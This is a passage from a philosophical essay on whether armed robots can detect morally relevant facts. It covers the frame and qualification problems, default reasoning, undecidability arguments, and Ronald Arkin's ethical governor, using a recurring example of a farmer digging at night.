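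Prototypes do not seem to help the particularist much, because resemblance to a set of typical examples is itself a pattern, though perhaps one that nobody could turn into a usable principle. Both sides generally accept that a table pairing every possible situation with a verdict would not count as a moral principle, since it would be full of irrelevant detail and would explain nothing. So Jackson, Pettit and Smith can be right that competent moral judgement follows a pattern, even if that pattern gives a designer nothing to write into a robot. Guarini, who also trained a network on moral cases, takes a middle position, in which contributory standards help explain how people compare cases.

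Dancy says that people learn from experience what to look out for. A mechanic who has worked on many engines finds the fault in the next one more quickly, even if he has never seen that fault before. McKeever and Ridge argue that a person needs at least an implicit grasp of exceptionless principles to judge reliably across the full range of new situations. Some particularists reply that moral skill can be wide-ranging and still fail in utterly novel circumstances. This is plausible about people, and if it is right, a machine that occasionally fails in a very strange situation may still have the skill.

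### Finite duties, open-ended evidence

Even if Ross's list of duties is complete, or morality contains only the duty never to kill anyone who is not attacking, the lieutenant still has to find out whether the man beside the road is attacking anyone. The irrigation schedule, the funeral and the curfew remain as relevant to that as before. She cannot apply the duty without forming a belief about the man, and if Fodor is right about belief, any fact may turn out to bear on it. Her moral judgement is therefore isotropic even if she has only one duty.

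Classical utilitarianism has a single principle, that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. Almost anything can affect happiness, and critics have long complained that an act's consequences are too many and too far-reaching for anyone to work out in time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a principle of this sort with the advice to buy low and sell high. The advice may explain perfectly what counts as success on the stock market, but it is little help in deciding what to buy. For example, whether shares in a coffee company are cheap may depend on a frost in Brazil, which the advice does not mention.

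The isotropy problem therefore does not depend on particularism. The laws of war are a finite text, but a robot that had to obey only these laws would still need to recognise unforeseen signs of surrender. A rule avoids the problem only if a sensor can measure everything the rule mentions. For example, a robot ordered not to fire at anything less than four metres long needs to measure only the target's length. An army might issue such an order, but no serious moral theory consists of rules like this.

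A critic could object that the schedule affects only what the lieutenant should believe, while the permissibility of killing the man depends on what the man is actually doing, so if he is a farmer, killing him is wrong whether or not his field gets water tonight. This is a reasonable use of "permissible", but under the Rendulic Rule, lawfulness depends on the information available at the time, so a schedule in the patrol's possession can determine whether a shot is lawful. On either use of the word, whoever decides whether to fire needs to consider the schedule.

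Particularism would still make a designer's task harder. If Ross is right, the designer could write seven duties into the software and then work on how the robot handles evidence and weighs one duty against another. If Dancy is right, a robot that had every non-moral fact about the hillside would still have to work out which facts were morally relevant and whether each counted for or against an action.

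### From the mind to morality

A common view in cognitive science is that thinking consists of manipulating mental representations according to rules of the kind a programmer could write. In *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?*, Horgan and Timmons (2009) observe that the frame problem has persistently resisted this approach. They draw lessons from the problem about how human cognition works, and argue that these lessons "bode well" for the claims that exceptionless general principles cannot fully capture morality and that people can master morality even if no such principles fully capture it.

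If people find what is relevant without applying programmable rules, it follows fairly naturally that they do not need a complete set of moral principles to judge well. The premise is the weak point. Decades of failure to solve the frame problem with explicit rules are some evidence for it, but the right rules might just be hard to find.

The claim about morality requires a larger inference, from how people think about a subject to what the subject is like. That inference fails in other subjects. People can often see that a sentence is ungrammatical without consulting a rule, but grammar may still be a system of rules. The rules of chess fit on a few pages and determine, for every position, whether one side can force a win. Strong players still judge many positions by trained intuition that they cannot fully explain, but this does not show that the rules have exceptions.

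Dennett's robots ran into the frame problem without any moral principles, and Briggs's ran into it with only one. We should therefore expect the frame problem whether or not exceptionless principles capture morality, so it is very weak evidence either way.

Horgan and Timmons's conclusion would be better supported if human judgement partly determined what is wrong. Suppose an act is wrong only if competent judges would, on reflection, find it wrong. If no set of principles captured their judgements, none would capture wrongness either. But many philosophers reject this assumption because they think even careful judges could all be mistaken. Jackson, Pettit and Smith also reason from human minds to morality, but they reach the seemingly opposite conclusion that there must be a pattern, because people can learn it. The two conclusions may be compatible, since competent judgement could follow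 a pattern too complex for anyone to state as a principle.

Of the two claims, the one about mastery matters more for armed robots. If people can judge well without exceptionless principles, perhaps a machine could too, and its designers would not have to wait for philosophers to agree on a list of duties. But they would still need a way to make the machine notice morally relevant facts such as the irrigation schedule.

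## Why the relevant circumstances cannot be listed in advance

The most direct way to make a robot notice the irrigation schedule is to put irrigation schedules on a list of things to check. Officers already brief soldiers in roughly this way, and the appeal of a long enough list is that it might reduce relevance detection to checking each item. The usual objection, that the list would have to cover too many combinations of facts, is correct, but it is the least serious difficulty.

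### Forty yes-or-no features

Suppose the designers settle on 40 yes-or-no features, such as whether the person is armed, whether he is running, whether his hands are up, and whether there is a curfew. These features can combine in 2^40 ways, or about 1.1 trillion. A panel of lawyers who ruled on one combination every second without a break would need about 35,000 years to rule on them all.

But nobody has to rule on each of the 1.1 trillion combinations separately. The single instruction "never fire at anyone whose hands are up" settles half of them. A scoring system would settle them all by giving each feature a weight, adding up the weights of the features that are present, and allowing the robot to fire only if the total is above some threshold. The lawyers would then have to debate only 41 numbers, the 40 weights and the threshold.

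Simple scoring fails when one feature changes the significance of another, which holists about reasons say happens in morality. The curfew counted against the man with the spade only if he had understood the announcement. Separate weights for "out after curfew" and "understood the announcement" cannot express this, so the designers also need a weight for the pair, and 40 features form 780 pairs. If the pair matters only when the loudspeaker van reached the man's street, they need weights for triples too, which brings the total to 10,700 weights. They would need a separate verdict for each of the 1.1 trillion descriptions only if the features combined without any pattern.

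Ten thousand weights are too many for a committee to set, but a computer can handle far more. The number of weights is therefore mainly an obstacle for people who write rules by hand.

An incomplete list is a worse problem. Adding a 41st feature doubles the number of complete descriptions and shows that each old description covered two kinds of case. Suppose the lawyers had approved firing at a man who lowers something metallic into a hole at two in the morning. The new feature is whether the field beside the road is due to be irrigated tonight. Their approval covered both a man beside a field that isn't due for water, who is probably laying a bomb, and a man beside a field that is, who is just as likely to be a farmer as a bomber.

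### Properties that nobody has named

The designers could keep adding features, but they would never have them all. Fodor illustrated this with an invented property. As Lormand explains it, a physical particle is a "fridgeon" if and only if Fodor's fridge is on, so Fodor can "change" every particle in the universe by unplugging his fridge. Anyone can define an unlimited number of similar properties, using a kettle or a neighbour's porch light, for example.

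Fodor considered a robot that has to keep its beliefs up to date. Assuming that most things stay as they are saves the robot work only if it describes the world in sensible terms. If it describes the world in terms of fridgeons, which no engineer would program into it, a single flick of a fridge's switch changes more things than the robot could ever record.

But the engineer leaves them out because she can already see that they are useless, and it is hard to write a rule that identifies useless properties. Fridgeons seem absurd because a particle can become one without anything happening to it. If the designers banned all properties of that kind, the robot would lose many that matter in war. When a ceasefire takes effect at noon, every soldier along the front becomes someone whom the other side has agreed not to attack, though nothing has happened to him. A field becomes due for water because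 the date has changed. These properties are formally a lot like being a fridgeon, but they matter because of what people have agreed and how they live, which nobody could work out from the form of the definition.

A small stock of basic terms would not settle which properties are relevant, even if, as a defender of lists might argue, every property a robot needs could be defined in terms of places, times and kinds of matter. The robot would have to construct "field due for water tonight" from those terms, and the same terms would let it construct irrelevant properties such as being a fridgeon. A robot with a closed feature list may also lack some of the basic terms it needs. If its only input is a camera, it has no record of the language in which the van announced the curfew.

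### Exceptions to the exceptions

Even if the designers have all the words they need, their rules will still have gaps. A robot should hold fire when a man raises his hands. That rule needs an exception for a man who raises his hands and then moves towards a rifle on the ground. The exception needs its own exception for a man who is kicking the rifle out of reach, which needs another for a man who is kicking it to a friend. Each exception is sensible, and there is no obvious point at which the designers can stop adding them.

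Researchers call the difficulty of listing every relevant circumstance in advance the qualification problem. John McCarthy's example was crossing a river in a rowboat. Someone can use the boat to cross if the oars and rowlocks are present, unbroken and the right fit for each other. People can add conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and somebody will still think of another.

McCarthy (1980), in *Missionaries and Cannibals*, made the same point with an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Someone who hears the puzzle suggests walking half a mile upstream and using the bridge, which the puzzle neither mentions nor rules out. When the questioner excludes bridges, he suggests a helicopter, and then a winged horse. When the questioner gives up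 and tells him the solution, he objects that the boat might leak, or that a sea monster might swallow it. McCarthy calls him "an inventive dunce". An enemy who wants a robot to make a mistake will be just as inventive, and also intelligent.

Legal rules are incomplete in the same way. Holton's *The Exception Proves the Rule* discusses the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's claim that nobody can state all the exceptions to a legal rule. Courts manage without a complete list because a judge can recognise a new exception when a case raises it. A robot that applies only the exceptions its programmers wrote down cannot do this.

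### One rule and a room full of soda cans

The soda-can robot that Briggs imagined had only one rule, against knocking down other people's towers. Its operator got around the rule with four movement commands: go straight, turn left, turn right and go backwards. The rule doesn't mention any of these, so the robot has to work out from its position which movements would break the rule.

Listing every forbidden movement would be impractical. Four commands make more than a million sequences of ten, and which of them do damage depends on where the towers are. A programmer can instead have the robot predict, before each movement, whether anything will fall over. This solves the problem of the number of sequences but not that of exceptions, such as a sloping floor, which may make the prediction wrong. Briggs adds that the programmer's task becomes "a nightmare" if the robot can also move, throw or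 repaint things. The robot identifies each tower's owner by colour, so an operator might get it to paint the red tower green and then order it to knock down a green tower.

His attempts to protect the robot against lying operators caused another problem. One version stopped believing anything the operator said once he had given an unethical order. This defeated the malicious operator, but ordinary users found that the robot became useless. One had forgotten which tower was which and could not explain his mistake because the robot no longer believed him. A rule about cans does not distinguish an operator who has forgotten something from one who is plotting. Briggs suggests that the robot could find out whether the operator knows the rule, whether he realises what his command will do, and whether he still wants it done. The operator can lie about these too, and Briggs admits that the robot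 would be judging someone's honesty by more of what he said.

Giving the robot every inference rule it could need would not be enough either. It might then stall, like Dennett's later robots, because there are too many possible tricks to check. Briggs describes a robotic weapon that is still computing millions of ways in which its operators might be misusing it when the enemy attacks. He proposes that the robot keep a measure of how far it trusts its operator and use this to decide how much checking to do, but he does not fully explain how it would calculate the measure. Briggs imagined these trials rather than running them, so they illustrate how such a robot could fail but provide no evidence of how often it would.

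### Rules with a clause for everything else

Logicians can replace the list of exceptions with one general clause, as the Canadian computer scientist Raymond Reiter did with default rules. Under such a rule, a robot would conclude that a man who has raised his hands is surrendering, unless what it knows is inconsistent with his surrendering.

McCarthy's own method is called circumscription. It introduces a catch-all term, such as "abnormal", and uses it to state the rule:

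*If x has raised his hands and x is not abnormal, then x is surrendering.*

The method then assumes that as few things are abnormal as the known facts allow. More exactly, of all the ways the world could be given those facts, it keeps only the ones in which the set of abnormal things could not be smaller. If the facts don't require the man to be abnormal, the method treats him as normal, and the robot concludes that he is surrendering. The same method rules out the bridge and the sea monster, because nothing in the puzzle requires them to exist. If somebody adds that there is a bridge, the conclusion that there is none no longer follows, so circumscription is non-monotonic.

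Now suppose the robot has recorded that the man has a grenade in one of his raised hands. It will still conclude that he is surrendering unless it also has the sentence "a man holding a grenade is abnormal." Somebody has to write that sentence, and another for a man with a detonator. The exceptions have moved from the rule into the sentences about what is abnormal, and those sentences amount to a list of relevant facts. Reiter's version has the same gap, because holding a grenade is consistent with surrendering until somebody writes a sentence that rules out the combination.

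McCarthy acknowledged this. In *The Need for Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, another part of the same 1980 paper, he describes the conclusions of circumscription as conjectures that the stated facts include "all the relevant facts". That is true by convention in a puzzle, but beside a real river, he says, one would treat the result only as a hypothesis. He also observes that a program could carry out its plan immediately or, more cautiously, first look for further facts that might change it. A great deal depends on that choice in a weapon, and circumscription does not determine when or where to look further.

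A robot can use probabilities to treat a bridge as unlikely without ruling it out, but it has to consider the bridge before it can assign it a probability. McCarthy argues that people usually settle on the normal reading of the puzzle before they think of bridges or sea monsters, let alone how probable they are. The example of the lieutenant on the hillside supports him, since she could calculate how the irrigation schedule changed the odds only after her interpreter had mentioned it.

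Moral philosophers have a similar device. A review of McKeever and Ridge's book *Principled Ethics* mentions an appendix on Richard Holton's "That's It" principles and how they differ from the authors' own "default principles". Holton's kind of principle says that an act with certain features is wrong provided that "that's it", meaning that nothing else relevant obtains. An argument using one might go:

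1. Shooting a man who has raised his hands is wrong, if that's it.
2. This would be shooting a man who has raised his hands.
3. That's it.
4. So this would be wrong.

If the man turns out to be holding a grenade, the third line is false, so the argument no longer supports its conclusion. The fourth line still follows from the first three, so this approach needs no special logic. It also lets someone agree with Dancy that any familiar principle may have exceptions and still reason from principles. But the third line is a claim about all the other facts, and a robot that could tell when it was true could already detect which facts are relevant. This is not much of an objection to Holton, who was writing about the role of principles in moral reasoning, not how to search for facts.

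Choosing the right default helps. If a robot presumes that a person whose status is in doubt is a civilian, as the law requires, its oversights are more likely to spare a fighter and less likely to kill a civilian. But some kinds of evidence must override the presumption, or the robot would never fire, and that evidence has exceptions too, as in the case of the irrigation schedule.

### What undecidability proves

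Two works go further and use the theory of computation to argue that no machine could always judge correctly. In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) imagine a villainous engineer, apparently reformed, who delivers software for controlling a railway switch, with its source code. A robot should detain her if some input would make the software send a train onto a track where people are working, and otherwise let her go. The code determines the right answer, but they prove that no program can find it in every case.

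The proof relies on the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will ever stop. Suppose a checker could always do this. We could then write a program Q that takes the text of any program and uses the checker to find out whether that program stops when given its own text. If it does, Q runs forever; if it doesn't, Q stops. When given its own text, Q therefore stops if and only if it does not stop. This is impossible, so no such checker can exist.

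Englert and colleagues then turn questions about halting into questions about railway software. For any program P with a fixed input, they describe control software that accepts a message of any length, runs P for as many steps as the message has characters, and sends the train onto the closed track only if P has stopped by then. This software always finishes quickly. But a message that causes a disaster exists if and only if P eventually stops, so a robot that could correctly judge all control software could also solve the halting problem. In their military version, drones land on suspicious vehicles, inspect the autopilot software and use deadly force only if the software is malicious.

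The proof is sound, but it requires messages of unlimited length. If the switch accepts only 40-bit messages, there are 1.1 trillion of them, and a computer testing a million a second would finish in under two weeks. Testing every 400-bit message is infeasible, though an analyst can often show that a program is safe without doing so. Englert and colleagues acknowledge that their result concerns the worst case and that the troublesome cases may be rare. They add that "most" programs is surprisingly hard to define, because there are infinitely many programs and the proportions depend on the encoding.

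The theorem does not establish how often a robot will misjudge programs in ordinary use, which could be one time in a billion or every other time. Englert and colleagues recommend that manufacturers supply a machine-checkable proof that their software meets its specification. An inspector who rejects all software without such a proof does not need to solve the halting problem, although he will reject some harmless software. The rarity of hard cases is less reassuring when the programmer is a saboteur, because she can deliberately make her program hard to check.

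They also worry that a government could use their theorem to excuse an unlawful killing as a provably unavoidable exception. This would be a bad excuse, because the theorem establishes that any such robot will get some cases wrong, but not that this particular killing had to be one of them.

The railway case also differs from the isotropy problem in that everything relevant is in the source code, and the hard part is the computation. The lieutenant had an easy computation to do, but first had to recognize that an irrigation schedule was relevant, so even a machine that could solve the halting problem would still need someone to tell it about the schedule.

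Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, applies the halting problem to the weapon's reasoning. In his example, a drone is flying to destroy aircraft at an enemy base when it detects what seem to be civilians gathering nearby, presumably as human shields. Its commitments, learned from data, are to destroy military targets, minimise collateral damage and respect international law. If it fails to reach a new decision, it continues the strike. Passamonti argues that no separate "Moral Checking Machine" could determine in advance whether the drone would reach a decision. He concludes that machines that learn their moral principles in this way cannot be moral agents.

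The theorem does not prove this much. The halting problem shows that no single checker can work for every program, but people can still prove that particular programs stop. Passamonti says his argument covers neural networks, but a typical image-recognition network turns a picture into a score in a fixed number of arithmetical steps, so it always finishes. An engineer could also add a timer that calls off the strike if the drone has not decided within two seconds. The drone in the example is dangerous largely because its designers made attacking the default.

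Passamonti concedes that some of the drone's decisions may be computable. He also assumes that a human operator would always reach a decision, which is doubtful because people sometimes freeze. A timer only guarantees that the drone does something, and calling off the strike may be a mistake. But his example starts after the drone has noticed the civilians and begun to reconsider, so the drone has already solved the problem of relevance.

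### Breadth and depth

People handle open-ended evidence with finite brains, so a finite machine might too. But people don't work from a list of relevant facts, so their ability doesn't show that anyone could write one. Similarly, an English speaker can understand a sentence nobody has uttered before, without a catalogue of sentences. People also miss relevant facts. For example, the lieutenant would have fired if the interpreter had been asleep.

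Any finite agent has to leave something out. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, treat this as a trade between how much an agent considers and how deeply it reasons. They represent a moral problem as a network of people or other entities, with a link wherever the state of one may affect another. An agent's breadth, b, is the number of entities and links that it represents separately. Its depth, H, is the number of steps ahead for which it follows the consequences of an act. In their simplified model, the cost of thinking is

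αb + βbH^p,

where α and β are positive constants and p is at least 1. The cost cannot exceed the agent's budget, B, so greater breadth leaves less for depth. Suppose, for example, that α, β and p are all 1 and the budget is 1,000. An agent that represents 10 entities and links can look 99 steps ahead. With 100 it can look 9 steps ahead, and with 500 only one. The exact figures depend on the formula, which Kanwal and colleagues chose partly because it is easy to work with, but any agent with limited time faces some trade of this kind.

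Their worked example is about moderating an online network of five users: two extremists, two moderates and a "connector" who links the two groups. The moderator can sanction only the extremists, or the connector as well. If she looks two steps ahead, sanctioning all three seems better because it quickly stops extreme views from spreading. It scores −0.088, compared with −0.297 for sanctioning only the extremists. If she looks ten steps ahead, sanctioning all three seems worse, at −0.715 compared with −0.581, because the connector's resentment gradually reaches everybody. Over an unlimited future, it is worse by about 0.32.

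Too little breadth leads to the same mistake, and looking further ahead does not correct it. If the moderator's categories lump the connector together with the extremists, she has to treat all three alike, so she cannot choose the better option. A robot with a closed feature list can have the same problem. If it cannot distinguish a farmer digging on his night to irrigate from anyone else who digs in the dark, it must treat them alike however long it reasons.

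Kanwal and colleagues also suggest how people might manage with so little thinking on the spot. They model virtue ethics, which emphasises good character over calculation, as a policy with a depth of zero. The agent has already learned from experience how to respond, and does so without deliberating. This is efficient when there is no time to think, but they note that it is sensitive to context.

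The framework does not explain how an agent finds out what is relevant. Kanwal and colleagues start from a network that already contains every morally relevant entity, and they assume that the agent knows how each affects the others. Their "allocation rule" then selects which entities to represent separately and how many steps to look ahead. The rule takes the complete state of the world as its input, and the computation needed to apply it does not count against the budget. This simplification is reasonable for comparing strategies on paper, but in a robot, applying the rule could be the most demanding step, because the robot would have to examine the irrigation schedule to decide whether it was worth examining.

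## What a rule-based weapon controller does with an unforeseen fact

Ronald Arkin's ethical governor is probably the best-known attempt to put a list of morally relevant facts into an armed robot. The software checks each lethal action the robot is about to take against coded constraints and blocks any that violate them. According to Communications of the ACM, Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, proposed the project to the US Army Research Office in 2006, and the Defense Department might never use the system. He named it after the governor James Watt used to keep steam engines running within safe limits.

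Arkin published the design in a technical report in 2007 and a book in 2009. *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (Schneier, 2008) quotes the report's conclusion, where Arkin calls his first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision". He also considered it a "daunting" problem, which he had not yet solved, to turn international treaties into something a machine can use.

### From a camera image to a decision

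Suppose a drone's control software has found some enemy soldiers and proposes to bomb them. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe how the governor handles the proposal:

1. The perceptual system labels the target and attaches a degree of certainty, such as "combatant, 90 percent". The target counts as "discriminated" only if the certainty reaches a threshold that people set before the mission.
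2. An evidence generator combines these labels with the map, the mission orders and any outside intelligence. It produces short logical assertions, such as TargetDiscriminated, and posts them to a shared memory called the evidence blackboard.
3. An interpreter compares the blackboard with the robot's prohibitions. One of them reads "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark". If both assertions are on the blackboard, the governor blocks the attack.
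4. If no prohibition applies, the interpreter looks for an obligation to attack, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. Without one, the robot holds fire.
5. An estimator searches through weapons, aiming patterns and release positions for a combination that is likely to destroy the target with as little harm to civilians as possible. If even the best combination would do too much harm for a target of that importance, the robot holds fire.
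6. The last component either passes the attack on to the weapons or suppresses it. If a constraint has blocked the attack, the governor notifies the operator which one.

The prohibitions come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, which are an army's orders about when its forces may fight. The obligations come only from the rules of engagement.

The governor recomputes its evidence each time the control software proposes an action, so it does not have to infer what has stayed the same since the previous proposal. Recomputing avoids the original frame problem, but it is practical only because the governor checks so few kinds of fact.

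### The formal condition

Arkin and his co-authors write P for the set of everything the robot could do, ρ for the response it actually makes, and P_l-unethical for the set of lethal responses that are unethical. The governor has to ensure that, for every ρ,

ρ ∉ P_l-unethical,

where ∉ means "is not a member of". If the control software proposes an unethical lethal response, the governor replaces it with an acceptable alternative or with ø, the null response.

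This condition does not explain how to tell which responses are unethical. The constraints do that, and the published algorithm amounts to the following test. The robot may fire only if

D and not F1 and not F2 … and (O1 or O2 or …) and K.

D means that the target has been identified as a legitimate one. Each F is the condition of one prohibition, each O is the condition of one obligation, and K means that a proportionate way of attacking exists. The algorithm also requires that the attack be militarily necessary and that somebody has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it.

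If the designers did not foresee a reason to hold fire, the rules lack an F, and the robot goes ahead as if it had checked that condition and found it false. Leaving out an unforeseen reason to fire, an O, can only make the robot fire less often. People may still die if the robot fails to stop a bomber, but the omission does not make the robot kill anyone.

### A funeral and a taxi

Arkin's group tested a prototype in MissionLab, a robot simulator. A simulated drone patrolled an area with two "kill zones", the only places where it was allowed to attack. The group set the drone's control software to propose attacking every enemy unit it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to block.

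In one scenario, which Arkin and colleagues based loosely on a real event, enemy soldiers are attending a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone. The evidence generator posts that the target is discriminated, is a gathering of soldiers, is in the kill zone and is close to a cultural landmark. The prohibition on attacking cultural property applies, so the governor blocks the attack.

In another scenario, an enemy convoy is surrounded by a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a stationary taxi. The robot has orders to attack convoys, and no prohibition applies to this one. The designers rated the importance of such targets at 2 on a scale of 1 to 5, which in their table permits only low collateral damage. The estimator starts with the most effective weapon, a 500-pound bomb with a 90 percent chance of destroying a small convoy, compared with 20 percent for a Hellfire missile. It rejects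 release positions that would damage the hospital or the apartment building. It settles on one that spares both but may kill whoever is in the taxi, and the governor permits the attack.

The prototype did the logic and the search by itself, but its designers supplied most of the morally important facts. They marked the buildings on the map, classified a cemetery as a cultural landmark, rated the targets and made up the weapons' statistics. The simulation also assumed that the robot could identify enemy soldiers. Arkin and his co-authors acknowledge that accurate identification was "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations", although they expect robots eventually to do it better than people. The demonstrations therefore support the modest claim that the governor can apply its constraints to facts that people give it.

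In the funeral scenario, the governor reaches a verdict that many people would accept, but only because the funeral is in a cemetery and cemeteries are on its list. None of the assertions that Arkin's group lists mentions mourning or burial. If the soldiers had been burying their dead in an orchard, the governor would have had no prohibition to apply. It would also protect soldiers firing mortars from among the gravestones, although cultural property can lose its legal protection when an enemy fights from it.

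### Where the irrigation schedule gets lost

In this example, the governor is in a drone above the lieutenant's road. The commander has made the road a kill zone, ordered the robot to attack anyone laying a bomb there, and set the certainty threshold at 85 percent. The perceptual system classifies the man with the metal plate as a bomb-layer with 90 percent certainty, which was the lieutenant's first estimate, so the man counts as discriminated. There is no hospital or landmark nearby, the order obliges the robot to fire, and nobody else is close enough to be hurt, so the governor permits the attack.

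Because of the irrigation schedule, the lieutenant lowered her estimate to 50 percent and held fire. The robot could fail to respond to the schedule this way for any of three reasons.

**The robot does not sense it.** The schedule may be on a sheet of paper in the canal-keeper's house, where a drone's camera cannot see it. The governor can receive intelligence over a military network, but this helps only if somebody has put the schedule there. More sensors and better data links would reduce this failure, and Arkin expects both.

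**The robot senses the fact but has no predicate for it.** A predicate is a term, such as TargetWithinKillZone, that the software can use in an assertion. Suppose a patrol photographed the schedule last week and uploaded the picture. The evidence generator produces only the kinds of assertion its programmers provided for, and none of them is about water, so a sharper photograph would make no difference.

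**The robot has a predicate for the fact, but no constraint uses it.** Suppose engineers had added the predicate FieldDueForWater to help ground vehicles avoid mud. The blackboard now contains the true assertion that the field beside the road is due for water tonight. But the interpreter looks up only the assertions that its constraints refer to, and no constraint refers to water, so the robot shoots the man even though the decisive fact is in its memory.

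A programmer could repair the last failure by adding a prohibition on shooting anyone who digs beside a field due for water. But an insurgent with a copy of the watering schedule would then know which night he could safely lay a bomb. The schedule also has only evidential relevance, so it belongs in the calculation of certainty, where it would bring the figure below the threshold. Arkin's group had not settled how outside intelligence would change that figure, although they expected the method to be probabilistic. With any method, somebody would still have to supply the fact that irrigation involves digging at night.

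Other facts do belong among the prohibitions. If the insurgent commander's presence at his son's burial is a good enough reason not to shoot him, making the robot more certain of who he is will not give it that reason.

It would also be hard to learn from these failures. When the governor blocks an attack, the operator finds out which constraint was responsible and can correct it if it was wrong. The operator gets no such report when a wrongful attack goes ahead because a constraint was missing. Arkin's ethical adaptor, a separate component, could restrict the robot's weapons afterwards, but only if somebody discovered that the dead man was a farmer.

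### A planner with explicit moral considerations

Perhaps the fault lies in the governor's simple logic. Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, present a much more flexible system, which plans several steps ahead and can take account of conflicting moral theories. It is based on a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice. The model consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action in each state will lead to each other state. To this, Kolker and colleagues add a finite set of moral theories, a ranking of those theories, and a finite set, C, of moral considerations. Each consideration has five parts:

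c = ⟨W, J, Q, ⪰, ≈⟩.

- W is the type of information the consideration uses, such as a number for well-being, or true or false for whether somebody has broken the law.
- J is a judgement function. It extracts this information from a single step, given the state before, the action and the state after.
- Q combines the judgements about possible futures, using their probabilities.
- ⪰ ranks the results from better to worse.
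- ≈ tests whether two results are close enough to treat as the same, which helps the algorithm determine when to stop.

Their example concerns Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. In the simplest version, a new supply will arrive in two hours, and Hal has a 60 percent chance of dying in each hour that he waits. If he steals Carla's insulin, both survive with probability 0.6, only Hal dies with probability 0.15, only Carla dies with probability 0.15, and both die with probability 0.1. If each death counts as −10, the expected value of stealing is

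0.15 × (−10) + 0.15 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−20) = −5.

Hal has only a 16 percent chance of surviving if he waits both hours, so the expected value of waiting is −8.4. A utilitarian theory therefore favours stealing, while a theory that forbids any chance of breaking the law favours waiting.

To deal with such conflicts, the planner considers how each plan might turn out. It counts an objection to a plan's outcome whenever, according to one of the theories, another plan could have turned out better and had better prospects from the start. It then chooses the plan with the fewest expected objections. In a larger version of the example, it recommended stealing when the two lives had equal rank, with a score of 0.109. Adding an absolute rule against theft raised the score to 0.237 without changing the recommendation. Replacing that rule with one that permits theft with compensation lowered the score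 to 0.147, and Hal left Carla as much money as he could.

People supply the list of considerations, C, as part of the problem they give to the planner. Kolker and colleagues leave the choice of moral theories to "stakeholders", such as owners, regulators and the people affected. For the insulin case, Kolker and colleagues wrote the states, probabilities and judgement functions themselves.

Suppose Carla had left Hal a voicemail telling him to take whatever he needed. Taking the insulin would then not be theft. But the judgement function depends only on the states and the action, and no state records the voicemail. The rule against stealing would therefore still count against the plan. A designer could add voicemails to the states and still forget to make the judgement function use them.

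The planner accounts for uncertainty about which of the listed outcomes will occur and which of the listed theories is right, but it cannot represent the possibility that either list is incomplete. Kolker and colleagues do not claim that it can, and they recommend their current algorithm for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny. W can hold any type of information, so the formalism could accommodate the voicemail once somebody thought to include it.

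### Narrow missions

Arkin could reply that his robots do not need to understand the whole of human life. The simulated drone follows a set route and may attack only certain kinds of target in certain places. He thinks the rules for such a mission are mostly plain, and told Robohub that the logic "doesn't have to be deep because it is so explicit in many cases".

This is a reasonable description of the rule against attacking hospitals, but an explicit rule can still be hard to apply. The order to attack anyone laying a bomb on the road was very clear, yet the robot was wrong about whether the man was laying one.

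Narrow missions are, however, easier to test. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, proposes scoring a weapon by simulating many variants of a mission, with the convoy and the taxi as the example. This later work had funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency. On one of its scales, 0 means the proposed use is illegal, 1 means it meets the minimum legal standard, and higher numbers mean it exceeds that minimum. Letters mark ethical abilities that go beyond the law.

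They discuss four concerns that the law does not fully cover: honour, the effect on the population after the war, dilemmas such as how to respond to child soldiers, and deliberate efforts to reduce civilian harm. All four seem worth adding to the governor's list, but the governor would still be limited to what is on the list.

Simulating many variants of the mission should reveal constraints that fail when, say, the taxi is closer or the hospital is further away. But people have to specify what can vary. If nobody thinks to vary the purpose of the taxi's journey, the simulations will never include a passenger who has come to negotiate the convoy's surrender.

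Arkin can also reply that a robot need only do better than soldiers. He argues in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* that robots could behave more ethically in battle than people currently do. The governor's demonstrations provide no evidence either way, because they did not compare it with soldiers.

### Refusal by default

The governor protects best against unforeseen facts by blocking any attack for which the robot has no positive ground. If the certainty is below the threshold, the robot holds fire, and Arkin and colleagues suggest that it could then try to identify the target better. Suppose a beekeeper walks by in a white suit and veil, carrying a can of smoke. Nobody has programmed the robot to recognise beekeepers, but the governor will block an attack on him as long as the perceptual system gives a low probability that he is a fighter.

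Refusal by default can protect people even in situations the robot's designers did not foresee, but only when the robot lacks a ground for firing. It does not protect the man with the spade, because he looks like a bomber and the robot therefore seems to have such a ground.

The invented figures for the night-digging case show how much the missing schedule can matter. Imagine 1,000 sightings of a man digging beside the road, each of which looks 90 percent likely to be a bomber. In 900 of them he is laying a bomb, and in 100 he is a farmer. A robot without the schedule shoots all 1,000 men, though its 90 percent estimate is accurate on average. But 180 of the sightings, 90 of farmers and 90 of bombers, fall on nights when the field is due for water. A robot that used the schedule would hold fire on those nights and shoot the other 820 men, ten of whom would be farmers. The missing fact therefore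 accounts for 90 of the 100 farmers' deaths, which can't be seen from the 90 percent estimate alone.

A more cautious commander could raise the threshold to 95 percent. The robot without the schedule would then never fire, which would save all 100 farmers but let all 900 bombers finish their work. The robot with the schedule would calculate an almost 99 percent probability of a bomber on nights when the field was not due for water, so it could still stop 810 of them. Extra caution can make up for a missing fact, but it means holding fire in many cases where an attack would have been justified, which may be acceptable on some roads.

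With the commander at his son's grave, the robot would be right about who he was, and the law would allow the attack. If shooting him there is still wrong, the mistake is to treat his identity as enough to justify the attack. When there is an unforeseen reason to hold fire, refusal by default therefore protects people only if the robot's grounds for firing are both sufficient and true, and in the farmer's case they were false.

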